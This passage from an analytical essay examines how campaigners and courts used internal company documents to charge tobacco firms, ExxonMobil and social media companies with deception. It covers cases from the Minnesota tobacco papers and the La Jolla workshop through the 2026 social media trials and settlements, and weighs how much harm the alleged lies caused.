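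The organizers themselves published a summary of this meeting, *Establishing Accountability for Climate Change Damages* (Shulman 2012), which quotes many of the participants by name. The summary is candid, but because the organizers chose to publish it, it may well leave out some of what people said.

Much of the talk was about documents. Walburn said her team in Minnesota had set out from the start to obtain Philip Morris's internal papers and make them public. The case eventually uncovered some 35 million pages. Her team no longer had to win a battle of experts over what causes cancer, because it could tell the jury to "just look at the companies' own words". The participants thought oil companies might have similar papers, and they discussed possible ways to get them, including lawsuits, congressional hearings, grand juries and a subpoena from "a single sympathetic state attorney general".

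This was three years before journalists published Exxon's early research on warming, which raises the question of whether the group had reached a verdict before it saw the evidence. Participants already had some evidence. One cited memos from a 1998 "climate denial" plan that involved most of the major oil companies, and Oreskes had public relations memos from a coal industry group. Investigators often suspect someone before they can prove anything, and the organizers claim in their preface only that incriminating documents "may well exist".

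The participants also discussed whom to sue. One advantage of suing power companies and other emitters was that lawyers could easily show how much carbon they had put into the air. Producers of coal, oil and gas only sell the fuel, so the lawyers agreed that a case against them would need to make evidence of a conspiracy prominent. Richard Ayres, an environmental attorney, suggested using the racketeering law. He admitted it was not certain to win, but thought it "would effectively change the subject to the campaign of deception". His proposal was an example of what Deborah Stone had described as political groups moving a problem from the category of by-product to that of cover-up.

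Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute previewed his calculations of how much of the carbon in the atmosphere came from each large producer's fuel. The institute had put this accounting first in its action plan, ahead of research into what producers had done to obscure the science. Angela Anderson of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the figures could help a coordinated campaign identify key climate "wrongdoers". Oreskes imagined telling the public how much of the sea level rise at Key West or Venice was due to Exxon. Glantz thought this was a good tactic, because a company that disputed the figure would have to argue that it was responsible for only half a foot of flooding rather than a foot.

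Someone raised the good objection that Americans in the political middle might think it unfair to go after a company for emissions from the decades before it knew carbon dioxide was harmful. In Shulman's summary, the response was to suggest a poll, which would show how the public would react to the accusation but not whether it was fair.

Claudia Tebaldi, a climate scientist, made the bluntest argument for anger. She said that convincing people a problem exists is different from mobilizing them, and that "To mobilize, people often need to be outraged." This is also the central claim of Gamson's theory. But Tebaldi was one of the strictest people at the meeting about evidence. When Oreskes questioned whether scientists should apply their usual standard of proof in public debate, Tebaldi replied that she saw no reason to be less skeptical when talking to the public.

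The people who knew most about public opinion were the most worried. Daniel Yankelovich, a co-founder of the opinion research group Public Agenda, told the others that "you do not want to demonize the industry", because the aim was to make companies more receptive to public pressure. "The more adversarial the discourse, the more minds are going to be closed," he warned. He thought lawsuits worked best once the public had decided how it felt about an issue, which he expected to take another three to five years. He conceded to Ayres that a case about disinformation could help move public opinion, as it had with tobacco.

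Jim Hoggan, a public relations expert, advised against getting into a public fight with an opponent who would enjoy it, since it would damage both sides' reputations. He wanted to avoid getting stuck on whose fault climate change was. But he suggested saying instead that coal, oil and gas companies were engaged in "a fraudulent attempt to stop the development of clean energy", an accusation that seems very likely to start a fight.

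Others had their own reasons for caution. Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, feared that too hostile a tone would help those spreading doubt, and Lewis Branscomb, one of the organizers, hoped to find people in the industry who would change their minds. Glantz was skeptical about cooperation because he had seen tobacco companies use meetings with health officials to gather intelligence. Still, he thought campaigners would probably have to work with energy companies eventually, because people need energy, whereas cigarettes are useless.

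Shulman lists tone among the workshop's unresolved issues, but ends by seeing "glimmers of an emerging consensus" on legal action combined with "a narrative that creates public outrage". The stated purpose was "not to demonize industry" but to reveal collusion and fraud. At least four participants were on record against an adversarial approach, so the consensus looks more like something the organizers hoped for.

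Critics found the report sinister. In *Accountability for Climate Change Damages*, Bergkamp (2015) quoted its phrase about outrage as evidence that the movement "seeks to manipulate public opinion". The participants did discuss how to change public opinion, as any campaign does. Whether that was manipulation depends on whether what they planned to tell people was true, and readers can't determine that from the minutes of a strategy meeting.

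### "Exxon: Revelations & Opportunities"

By the start of 2016, campaigners had the documents they had hoped for, and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, had subpoenaed ExxonMobil. On January 8, a small group of activists met in Manhattan at the offices of the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity funded from the fortune of the founder of Standard Oil, ExxonMobil's predecessor.

Three days earlier, an activist named Kenny Bruno had emailed the group a draft agenda headed "Exxon: Revelations & Opportunities". The agenda listed possible common goals. The best known is "To establish in public's mind that Exxon is a corrupt institution" that had pushed humanity toward climate chaos. Others were to delegitimize the company as a political actor, make officials refuse its donations, persuade investors to sell its shares, and put Exxon and the climate at the center of the 2016 election.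 The Washington Free Beacon's *Memo Shows Secret Coordination Effort Against ExxonMobil by Climate Activists, Rockefeller Fund*, which published the agenda that April, also quotes its questions about which possible legal actions had the best prospects: "For getting discovery? For creating scandal?"

Four years after La Jolla, the target had narrowed from an industry to a single company. Nothing in the agenda suggests that anyone was worried about demonizing it, but the comparison may be unfair because an agenda only lists topics, and anyone who objected would have done so at the meeting. *ExxonMobil, Rockefellers face off in climate battle* (Olinga, 2016) reported that the group decided to go after the company through official investigations and lawsuits. That doesn't show whether the group adopted the goal about corruption.

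The fund's explanations were not always consistent. Its director, Lee Wasserman, told Olinga that it had hosted the meeting to hear how leading advocates thought they should respond to "outrageous conduct". In March 2016, before the agenda became public, ExxonMobil complained about the fund's grants to journalists, and Wasserman replied in a statement to Fortune (2016) that "No specific company was targeted". He may have meant only the grants, but the statement was odd given that the fund had hosted a meeting two months earlier with Exxon's name at the top of the agenda.

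Wasserman gave the fullest explanation that December, in a New York Review of Books article written with David Kaiser, a member of the Rockefeller family. They pointed out that the email's author did not work for the fund. They admitted that the email contained "some rhetorical bravado" and said they had no particular interest in persuading the public that ExxonMobil was corrupt, but they thought the rest of the email was not far from the truth. Philanthropy New York's *Rockefeller Family Fund Calls ExxonMobil's Conduct 'Morally Reprehensible'* (2016) reported that the first part of the article had accused the company of "morally reprehensible conduct", so the disagreement with Bruno seems to have been mostly about his choice of words.

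"It's not really about Exxon," Wasserman told The Wall Street Journal, in a comment reprinted by energysecurityfreedom in *A Rockefeller Family Conspiracy?*, a newsletter hostile to the fund. He said the purpose was to help the public understand how urgently the world needed climate solutions. This is a plain statement that the campaign was using a culprit to draw attention to a diffuse harm. It doesn't suggest that Wasserman doubted the charge, which he and Kaiser had defended at length, with dozens of footnotes.

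ExxonMobil treated these records as proof of a plot. Its spokesman, Alan Jeffers, told Olinga that there was a "conspiracy" to misrepresent the company's position and tear it down. The company sued the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts to stop their investigations. In June 2017 its lawyer Justin Anderson gave the court the La Jolla report and the 2016 agenda, along with dozens of other exhibits (*Declaration of Justin Anderson*, 2017). Together, these documents present campaigners as wanting a sympathetic attorney general and later finding several.

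Some of the exhibits support part of that story. Matt Pawa, a lawyer who had spoken at La Jolla, attended a meeting with state attorneys general in March 2016. When a reporter contacted Pawa about it, an official in Schneiderman's office asked him "to not confirm that you attended". Officials who see nothing wrong with a meeting shouldn't need to hide who was there, and the request made the conspiracy charge easier to believe. Kaiser and Wasserman, whose article is also among Anderson's exhibits, acknowledge that the fund had told attorneys general about its concerns.

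The judge, Valerie Caproni, was unconvinced. In March 2018 she dismissed the suit, calling the company's allegations "extremely thin".

Records of this kind also show where campaigners disagreed, if someone wrote down the arguments. They are much weaker evidence of what the campaigners achieved. Schneiderman's subpoena is dated November 4, 2015, two months before the Manhattan meeting, so the meeting can't have caused it. The agenda also doesn't show whether the public came to think Exxon was corrupt.

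The Rockefeller fund was the leading funder of the Columbia University reporters who investigated Exxon for the Los Angeles Times, and their stories did not at first disclose the Rockefeller money. Steve Coll, the dean of Columbia's journalism school, told the Observer, in an article that Anderson also filed, that the project was entirely his idea and that the Rockefellers had no editorial control, but he accepted that such funding creates an "appearance problem".

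### How Big Tech became the new Big Tobacco

Nobody has published a planning record comparable to the La Jolla report for the campaign against social media companies. The evidence comes mainly from what the campaign's leaders did and said in public. It shows the comparison with tobacco spreading from person to person, but it is less clear who first decided to use it.

In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a Google employee, circulated a presentation asking colleagues to build products that distracted people less. In April 2017, after leaving the company, he told the television program 60 Minutes that a smartphone works like a slot machine. A few weeks later the comedian Bill Maher responded to the interview by calling the heads of social media companies "tobacco farmers in T-shirts". The following January, Marc Benioff, who ran the software company Salesforce, proposed regulating social media the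 way governments had regulated cigarettes. In February 2018 Harris and other former insiders launched the Center for Humane Technology, which joined the children's charity Common Sense Media in a campaign aimed at schools called "The Truth About Tech", a name very close to that of the anti-smoking campaign.

Harris's diagnosis was largely structural. He described a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", in which companies compete for people's attention and any company that holds back loses users to one that doesn't. On this account, a social media executive is in much the same position as Iris Young's factory owner, who can't raise wages without losing the order. The comparison with tobacco implies instead that the companies know their products are harmful. The campaign used both ideas, though they suggest different remedies.

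The same tension runs through *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary from September 2020 in which Harris has the leading role. Its director, Jeff Orlowski, had earlier made films about melting glaciers and dying coral. Near the beginning, he asks former employees of the big platforms what the problem is, and they struggle to answer. One says that there is no one bad guy. The film's acted scenes then invent a villain in human form. An actor plays three versions of a recommendation algorithm, who stand in a control room working out how to keep a teenage boy on his phone.

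Later that month Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive who also appears in the film, told a US House committee that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" in making its product addictive. This carried more weight than a comedian's joke because Kendall had been in charge of making money from the product. But he was giving his own interpretation, and he hadn't brought internal documents to support it.

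Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal research before leaving Facebook in May 2021, and their release was carefully planned. Whistleblower Aid, a legal charity, represented her, and she filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. In September, The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the documents. Haugen revealed her name on 60 Minutes on October 3 and testified to the Senate two days later. Later that month, a group of news organizations published further stories under a shared embargo.

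Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had sued cigarette companies as Connecticut's attorney general, said at Haugen's hearing that Facebook was facing a "Big Tobacco moment". Haugen made the same comparison, reminding senators that the government had acted once it realized tobacco companies were hiding the harm they caused. Yet she had told 60 Minutes that "No one at Facebook is malevolent" and blamed misaligned incentives, which was a more structural explanation than the headlines about her gave.

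Facebook responded much as ExxonMobil had. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company faced a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of it. Selective use might create a false picture even though coordination alone would not, because a few alarming pages can misrepresent a large body of research.

ExxonMobil had also accused its critics of cherry-picking, and Kaiser and Wasserman responded by inviting it to publish everything Schneiderman had demanded. When a company says its critics have quoted it out of context, usually only the company can supply the context. Facebook supplied a little before Haugen testified, publishing two of its own presentations on Instagram and teenagers with notes disputing the Journal's reading of them.

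## What company documents and courts have established

Lawsuits can make a company supply context its critics lack. A judge can order it to hand over documents it would never have published, and its executives can then explain them under oath. Cigarette makers have gone through this process far more thoroughly than oil companies. Social media companies mostly avoided it until 2026, when the first cases against them reached juries.

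### The cigarette makers' papers

The first big disclosure came in 1994, when thousands of pages stolen from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson reached reporters and Stanton Glantz. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had copied them. Minnesota sued the industry the same year and obtained the 35 million pages that Roberta Walburn later described at La Jolla. The companies tried to withhold many of them as confidential legal advice. The judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, ordered the release of about 39,000 of these, because attorney-client privilege doesn't protect clients who use their lawyers to further a fraud. Minnesota settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate, so the trial produced no verdict. But the settlement opened the papers to the public, and anyone can now search them online.

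Some tobacco company scientists took the evidence that smoking causes disease more seriously in private than their employers did in public. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature and reported that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That December the heads of the largest companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response with a public relations firm. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, telling readers they believed their products were "not injurious to health". An executive might honestly have believed that in 1954, when the evidence was new. It was much harder to believe by 1969, five years after the Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, when someone at Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product"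 in a paper on how to answer the industry's critics.

The papers on nicotine are more damaging because they are direct. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The company was then deciding whether to share its nicotine research with the Surgeon General's committee, and it withheld the research. When a later Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988, the industry's trade association said this contradicted common sense. In 1994 seven chief executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

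"Light" cigarettes scored low for tar on a smoking machine, but smokers who want nicotine can draw harder or cover the air holes in the filter with their fingers. In 1975 a Philip Morris researcher measured how people smoked Marlboro Lights and found that smokers who switched from regular Marlboros took in just as much smoke. The company went on selling Lights as the lower-tar choice for decades, and many smokers bought them instead of quitting.

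Publicly, the companies called smoking an adult custom and said they advertised only to make adults switch brands. But a 1974 presentation to R.J. Reynolds's board described people aged 14 to 24 as the source of the company's future business. Discussing Newport's success in 1978, a Lorillard executive wrote that "the base of our business is the high school student".

Anyone who searches 35 million pages written over half a century will find embarrassing sentences. A memo from one researcher doesn't show what a company decided to do, and some of the ideas in these papers were probably never acted on. A trial judge can hear the people who wrote them cross-examined and the company's explanation of what they meant, while a historian has only the papers.

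### The racketeering judgment

The Delaware judges were interpreting a contract when they ruled that the truth campaign had not vilified the industry. The same year, Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, decided whether the main charges against the industry were true.

The US government had sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written for organized crime. It had to prove that the companies had worked together in a pattern of fraud. Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months, and in August 2006 she issued an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She wrote that the companies had sold a lethal product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". She found that they had lied about the diseases smoking causes, addiction, their control of nicotine levels, light cigarettes,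 marketing to teenagers and the danger of secondhand smoke. She also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents.

The companies had argued that their statements were opinions in an honest scientific dispute. That defense failed largely because their internal papers showed staff and lawyers accepting in private what the companies denied in public. Kessler excused Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers, from her orders because it had broken with the others in the 1990s and admitted that smoking is addictive and causes disease. An appeals court upheld nearly all of her findings in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

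Two years earlier, Garfield Mahood's booklet had accused the industry of much the same lies, so the campaign's claims were strongly confirmed.

But the judgment is narrower than campaigners sometimes suggest. Under the fraud laws the government used, the crime is the scheme to deceive, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that any particular customer believed the lie. In 2000 Kessler had dismissed the government's claims to recover its medical spending on smokers, and in 2005 an appeals court ruled that the government couldn't use the racketeering law to take $280 billion of the companies' past profits. She therefore never had to work out how many people had smoked because of the deception.

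### What Exxon's scientists told the company

Reporters, not a court, produced the main evidence against Exxon. InsideClimate News began publishing its investigation in September 2015, using company papers and interviews with former employees. In July 1977 James Black, a senior Exxon scientist, told the company's top managers that scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for people to change the climate. A year later he warned that hard decisions about energy might be only five to ten years away. Exxon then fitted out an oil tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the ocean, and hired scientists to build climate models. In 1982 Roger Cohen, one of its research managers, wrote that a clear scientific consensus had emerged.

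The company's attitude seems to have changed later in the decade, as governments began to discuss limits on emissions. In a draft position from August 1988, an Exxon public affairs manager recommended that the company "Emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1997 the earth was warmer than it had been 20 years before, but Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry conference in Beijing that it was cooler.

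In 2000, an ExxonMobil advertorial headed "Unsettled Science" used an accurate but misleading graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic, to suggest that recent warming might be natural. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer who had collected the data, complained that the company was misusing them, since temperatures in one patch of ocean don't show how global temperatures are changing.

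ExxonMobil has always replied that it hid nothing, since its scientists published their work in journals. That is a good reply to the claim that Exxon kept global warming secret, especially since the National Academy of Sciences had published an estimate of future warming in 1979 and the NASA scientist James Hansen's testimony to the Senate made front pages in 1988. The slogan "Exxon knew" is accurate, but the US government knew too. The more serious charge is that the company paid for misleading advertisements that told newspaper readers something different from what its own scientists were writing, and the journal articles don't answer that.

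Before their study on consumers, Supran and Oreskes tried to measure that difference in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). They read 187 documents and recorded whether each accepted or doubted that climate change is real and caused by people. Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal papers accepted it. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt.

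ExxonMobil objected to the method. It commissioned a review from Kimberly Neuendorf, who wrote a standard textbook on this kind of analysis, and one of its vice presidents, Vijay Swarup, published a comment in the same journal in 2020. They complained that the researchers, who already held strong opinions about the company, had scored the documents themselves, and that their sample of advertorials was incomplete. The best objection was that the study partly compared what one company said with what another knew, since most of the advertorials from before the 1999 merger were Mobil's and most of the internal papers were Exxon's.

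Supran and Oreskes replied by analyzing the companies separately and adding more advertorials. They concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. The objection still has some force for the years before the merger, because Mobil's advertisements can't show that Exxon was two-faced, and the case against Exxon depends more on Raymond's speeches and a few company publications. It has no force after 1999, because the merged company had inherited both Exxon's scientists and Mobil's newspaper column, and it published "Unsettled Science" within months of the merger.

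In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the global temperature projections that company scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04, which is very close to the actual rate. Supran and colleagues also scored each projection's skill, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged 72%, compared with 38% to 66% for those Hansen presented to the Senate in 1988.

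These widely reported numbers are weaker evidence of what ExxonMobil knew than they seem. Some of the projections came from academic models that company scientists were only reporting, so their accuracy partly reflects that of climate science in general. No one in 1982 could know which forecasts would turn out right, and the internal papers discuss large uncertainties. The study does establish that ExxonMobil had no better private forecast that gave it reason to doubt the mainstream one. When the company told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on, its own researchers' best estimates suggested otherwise.

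When asked about the 2023 study, an ExxonMobil spokesman quoted Judge Barry Ostrager, who had written in the case New York lost that the company's employees were "uniformly committed to rigorously discharging their duties".

### What New York charged, and why it lost

In 2015, Eric Schneiderman subpoenaed Exxon for documents on what it had known about climate change and what it had told the public. The case had shifted to accounting by the time his successor, Barbara Underwood, sued in October 2018.

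ExxonMobil told investors that it planned for what governments might charge for carbon emissions by using a "proxy cost", which would rise to as much as $80 a ton in rich countries by 2040. New York claimed that the company's planners had often used lower figures or none, which made its projects and reserves look safer than they were. The state estimated that investors had lost between $476 million and $1.6 billion. ExxonMobil answered that the proxy cost was for forecasting world demand for oil and gas, and that it used a separate figure for the charges a particular project was likely to face.

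Ostrager heard the case without a jury in the autumn of 2019 and ruled for ExxonMobil that December. He found that the state had failed to prove any misstatement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor, and noted that it had produced no investor who claimed to have been misled. The state lost even though New York's securities law, the Martin Act, doesn't require it to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It had dropped its two other fraud claims on the last day of the trial.

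But the failed case was about investors and carbon prices. Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he did not intend to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. Nobody asked him to decide whether Raymond's speech or "Unsettled Science" was misleading, so ExxonMobil can't fairly use his opinion to answer a study of its climate forecasts.

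The history of tobacco litigation shows why a company's victory in court is not strong evidence that it did nothing wrong. Between 1954 and 1994 smokers and their families filed about 800 claims against cigarette makers, won only two at trial, and lost both on appeal. Yet for most of that time the companies were doing what Kessler later found to be fraud. The smokers lost because juries blamed them for smoking, because the companies could outspend them, and because the most important documents were still in the companies' files.

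New York, which lost its case against ExxonMobil, had the power to demand documents, spent more than three years using it and received millions of pages. If those documents had contained an easy case about lying to the public, the state would presumably have brought it, though there may have been legal obstacles, such as time limits on old statements. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported on documents New York's investigators had gathered, in which executives discussed how to play down concern about warming after the company had publicly accepted that warming was a risk. Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in 2019, alleging that it had deceived consumers as well as investors, which is much closer to the wrongdoing campaigners have in mind. The state's highest court allowed that case to proceed in 2022.

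### Boulder and the other climate suits

Most of the governments suing oil companies want money for the damage climate change has done to them. In 2018, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian company with a refinery near Denver. They allege that the companies sold fossil fuels while knowing the danger and misleading the public about it, and argue that the companies should pay part of the cost of wildfires, floods and heat.

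Courts have spent most of the years since then deciding whether anyone may bring such a case. The companies argue that a state can't use its own law to regulate pollution from all over the world. Hawaii's supreme court rejected that argument in Honolulu's case in 2023, but trial judges in Maryland and New Jersey accepted it in 2024 and 2025. Colorado's supreme court let Boulder's case proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court.

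The Supreme Court heard the appeal in the Boulder climate case on October 5, 2026. The Trump administration urged the justices to end the suit (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the result (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The Court has not yet ruled. The argument gave few clues, and Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was an open question. The justices also asked whether they have the power to hear the case before trial, so they could send it back without deciding the main issue.

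The ruling won't decide whether the oil companies misled anyone. If the companies win, they will probably call it a vindication, but it will mean only that state courts are the wrong place to seek this money. A win for Boulder would let it start trying to prove its allegations.

### What Instagram's slides measured

The most famous sentence in the papers Frances Haugen copied is "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". It comes from a slide by Facebook's researchers, and The Wall Street Journal published it in September 2021. Many people took it to mean that Instagram had harmed a third of all teenage girls who used it.

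The figure comes from a survey in which researchers asked Instagram users in several countries which of twelve problems they had recently experienced, such as loneliness, anxiety or dissatisfaction with their bodies. They then asked those with a problem whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or made no difference. Among teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies, about 32% said Instagram made it worse, 22% said it made it better and 46% said it made no difference.

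Another much-quoted result comes from a survey of more than 2,500 teenagers in Britain and the United States. Of those who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta a month later, objected that the Journal had left out context. For eleven of the twelve problems, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. About 1% of all the teenagers in the suicide survey said their suicidal thoughts had started on Instagram. Some of the research relied on conversations with only 40 teenagers, and the company said none of it could show cause and effect.

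Most of this is correct. The one-in-three figure applies only to girls who already had a problem, and people are not very good at knowing why they feel bad. A girl may blame Instagram for unhappiness that began at school. But the girls who said Instagram helped them may also have been wrong, so Facebook couldn't dismiss the bad answers as unscientific while relying on the good ones. Facebook's own researchers wrote the misleading summary on the slide. If the teenagers' answers were accurate, the 1% would be a large number of people, because the app has so many young users.

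The slides are therefore weak evidence that Instagram harms teenagers. They are somewhat better evidence about the company's honesty, because they show what it had been told. In March 2021, when Congress asked Mark Zuckerberg about children's mental health, he said the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with people could have positive effects. That may well be true, but he didn't mention the research his staff had presented on girls and body image.

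Later Meta documents are more serious. In 2021 an internal survey found that about one in eight Instagram users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week. Meta's regular public reports instead gave the share of views that went to posts breaking its rules, usually a tiny fraction of 1%. A court filing made public in November 2025 described an experiment from around 2020 in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project. It says the method was flawed, partly because people's expectations could have influenced their answers, which is a real problem in studies of this kind. One employee worried at the time that keeping quiet about the result would look like what the tobacco companies had done.

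### The trials of 2026

A Los Angeles jury was the first to decide a personal injury case about social media. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. A 1996 federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers challenged the products' design instead, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters.

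The jurors saw internal messages similar to those in the Minnesota archive. One said that to win with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens", as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported. Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep using Instagram as rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. The companies' lawyers pointed to medical records showing that Kaley had been emotionally and physically abused at home, and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. This focused the trial on the plaintiff, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon had advised in the 1980s, but the evidence was also relevant because abuse at home can cause depression whether or not a person uses Instagram.

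On March 25, after more than 40 hours of deliberation over nine days, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It also found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, according to Huamani and Ortutay in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. In California, a substantial factor is one that contributed more than trivially to a harm, and it needn't be the main cause. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% of the total. That percentage divides the damages between the two companies and doesn't measure how much of Kaley's depression Meta caused.

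The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and both companies appealed in July. The verdict is one jury's opinion of one woman's history, and other plaintiffs may have weaker cases. A Florida teenager whose case was next dropped his suit against Meta five days before trial, according to Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*. When the second Los Angeles trial began in the autumn, Meta settled during jury selection. That left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on November 2 that it had settled too.

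New Mexico has gone further against Meta than any other state, in two cases. In the first, the state accused Meta of misleading people about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for children, particularly from sexual predators. A jury agreed on March 24, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, and ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In the second, a judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community. In August he ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

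The New Mexico ruling is the closest any of these courts has come to a finding about a diffuse harm. The judge considered a whole state's teenagers, whereas the Los Angeles jury considered one person. But the finding that the company helped fuel a crisis doesn't establish how much it contributed.

The second New Mexico case concerned privacy, hate speech and misinformation on Facebook, and had little to do with children. In September a jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations of the state's consumer law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, for a possible total of $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that the judge, Francis Mathew, reduced this to $25 billion in October, or about $570 per violation. Because the calculation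 started from a count of violations, the size of the penalty does not measure how badly anyone was hurt.

The companies have so far avoided verdicts in the federal cases brought by schools and by the coalition of states. The first school district due for trial was Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, which sought more than $60 million for mental health programs and lessons about the dangers of social media. Its superintendent estimated that he spent a fifth of his working time on problems related to social media. In May the companies settled for about $27 million, slightly more than the district's annual budget. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026), citing figures released under a public records law, reports that Meta agreed to pay $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube a little over $2 million. More than 1,300 other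 districts are waiting, and the next trial, for a district in Tucson, Arizona, is due in February 2027.

A former principal of Breathitt County's high school told Bloomberg that students had sneaked phones into class, filmed fights, vandalized property and bullied each other online. The fault lies partly with an app's design and partly with teenagers, or with a school that let them have phones. A trial would have had to separate these causes, but the parties settled first.

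The largest case also ended in a settlement. A coalition of states sued Meta in 2023, after an investigation prompted by the Journal's stories about Haugen's documents, and the trial opened in Oakland on August 18. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, faced questions about "Take a Break", a feature that reminds teenagers to stop scrolling. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* reports that only 1.8% of teenagers were using the feature at one point, a figure Meta had not made public. The center represents families suing the companies, so it has an interest in choosing the worst numbers.

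On August 26, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion and to change its products for children. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the deal after questioning the lawyers about it (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta did not admit wrongdoing. It had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, and a company facing even a small chance of losing that much might settle a case it expected to win. So the settlement is weaker evidence of deception than the $375 million verdict in New Mexico, although it is about 45 times as large.

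### How much of the harm the lies caused

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people smoked for most of their lives, and that 20 of them would have quit in the 1950s if the cigarette companies had told the truth. The lies would then be responsible for what happened to those 20, but not for what happened to the other 80, who would have smoked anyway because they were addicted, enjoyed it, or didn't think much about being old. Nobody knows the real numbers, and proving that the companies lied to all 100 doesn't show how many would have quit.

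A month after Judge Kessler found that the companies had lied about light cigarettes, another federal judge allowed tens of millions of people who had bought them to sue together for as much as $800 billion. An appeals court stopped the case in 2008. It reasoned that although the companies had told everyone the same lie, some smokers had chosen lights because they seemed healthier and others because they liked the taste or the image, so a court would have to ask each of them.

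In 2006 Florida's supreme court broke up a class action on behalf of perhaps 700,000 sick smokers and threw out a $145 billion award, but it kept the jury's findings that the tobacco companies had sold a defective product and concealed its dangers. Later juries had to accept those findings. Each smoker, or the smoker's family, still had to prove that addiction to cigarettes had caused the illness, and the jury could divide the fault between smoker and company. In the closing arguments from these trials that Risi and Proctor analyzed, the companies' lawyers spent so much time on whether the smoker had really wanted to quit because the jury still had to decide about addiction and fault.

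Japan offers a rough check on how much smoking depended on the American companies' lies. A government monopoly sold cigarettes there until 1985, and more than 80% of men smoked in the mid-1960s. The monopoly was also reluctant to warn its customers, so Japan doesn't show how many people would smoke if sellers were honest. But it does suggest that smoking could become this common among men without the Plaza Hotel meeting.

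For climate change the share is even harder to estimate. Richard Heede calculated that about 3% of the carbon dioxide and methane that industry has released since 1751 came from the products and operations of ExxonMobil and the companies it absorbed. That is a large share for one company, but it doesn't measure the effect of its advertising. To estimate that, we would have to know what governments would have done without the advertising. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Oil companies had lobbied for that result, but so had coal companies and labor unions, and many senators had coal mines or car factories in their states. While a smoker can at least testify about what she believed when she bought the pack, nobody can say how many of those senators would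 have voted differently if Exxon and Mobil had been honest.

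## Did anti-industry advertising reduce youth smoking?

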